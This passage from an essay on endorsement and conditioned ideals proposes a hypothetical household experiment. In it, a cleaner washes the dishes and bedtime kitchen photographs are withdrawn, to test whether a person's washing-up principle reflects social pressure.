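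So accepting a restriction once is weak evidence of what people want of themselves. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, and that using the limits correlated with other signs of wanting to cut down. This is a good answer to the worry about careless choices, but it doesn't address the worry about conditioning, because a principle instilled by thorough conditioning would also last for 12 weeks and produce consistent answers.

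### A test of Friedman's case

None of these experiments changed the social pressure that might explain a person's ideals. A study of Friedman's case would have to remove that pressure and record the person's choices, stated ideals and feelings before and after. None of the researchers above proposes such a study, so the design that follows is only a suggestion.

The participants would be adults who do most of the washing up at home and believe that the rest of the household expects it of them. Everyone in the household would have to agree to take part, and the researchers should exclude homes with any sign of violence. For 12 weeks, a cleaner would come early each morning and wash whatever was left in the sink. During the first four weeks, the other members of the household would receive photographs of the kitchen taken at bedtime. The photographs would then stop for a randomly chosen half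 of the households. The cleaner would come to both groups, so they would differ only in whether anyone else could find out that the dishes had been left.

The researchers would collect four kinds of evidence:

- **Choices.** The bedtime photographs, which the researchers would go on receiving, would show whether the participant had washed up.
- **Ideals.** Each week she would say how much she wanted to wash up, whether she wanted that desire to prevail over her reluctance, and what she thought her family expected. Some participants would answer anonymously and others to an interviewer, and any difference would give an estimate of social desirability.
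- **Feelings.** Text messages on random evenings would ask about resentment, pride, guilt and relief, including on nights when she had left the dishes.
- **Later endorsement.** After six months and again after a year, she would say which weeks she would rather repeat, what she regretted, and how she felt about the way she had learned her principle. The researchers could also ask what she would pay to bring the photographs back, much as Allcott and colleagues asked people to value their time limits.

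The most informative results would be combinations:

| Washing up after the photographs stop | Stated ideal | Feelings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly stops | Fades | Relief | The ideal was largely a response to being watched |
| Continues | Stays the same | Resentment fades | She accepts the principle and disliked the supervision |
| Mostly stops | Stays the same | Guilt | She relied on supervision to live up to a principle she still holds |
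| Continues | Stays the same | Resentment lasts | She now puts the pressure on herself, as in Friedman's case |

Because the cleaner can wash the dishes, a woman who cares only about having a clean kitchen could leave them and go to bed. The study would therefore mainly measure the belief that she ought to wash them herself, which makes the test narrower than it might seem. That belief is close to the one in Friedman's case, but the researchers would have to ask about the two separately.

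The study should also include people whose principles most readers would dislike for different reasons, or would admire. One group might be men who learned as boys that housework is beneath them and who feel uneasy when they watch their wives do it. To limit moral bias, the researchers could decide before collecting data how to interpret lasting resentment or unease, apply the same rules to everyone, and have people with different moral views read the records.

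The experiment would need to be large. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.09, which Allcott and colleagues found for well-being, takes about 2,000. A first version could use fewer households and look only for large changes in behaviour.

Eight weeks without photographs might remove the influence of an audience but would hardly undo the effects of an upbringing, so for women in the last row of the table, the evidence after a year would matter most. If one of them had given up her principle by then without being argued out of it, and felt relieved and didn't miss it, that would be good evidence that her hatred of the dishes had been the better guide to what she cared about. Another might still hold the principle but no longer mind the work. Her later endorsement would be harder to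 interpret, because she might have found a value of her own in keeping house, or her training might have overcome her resistance.
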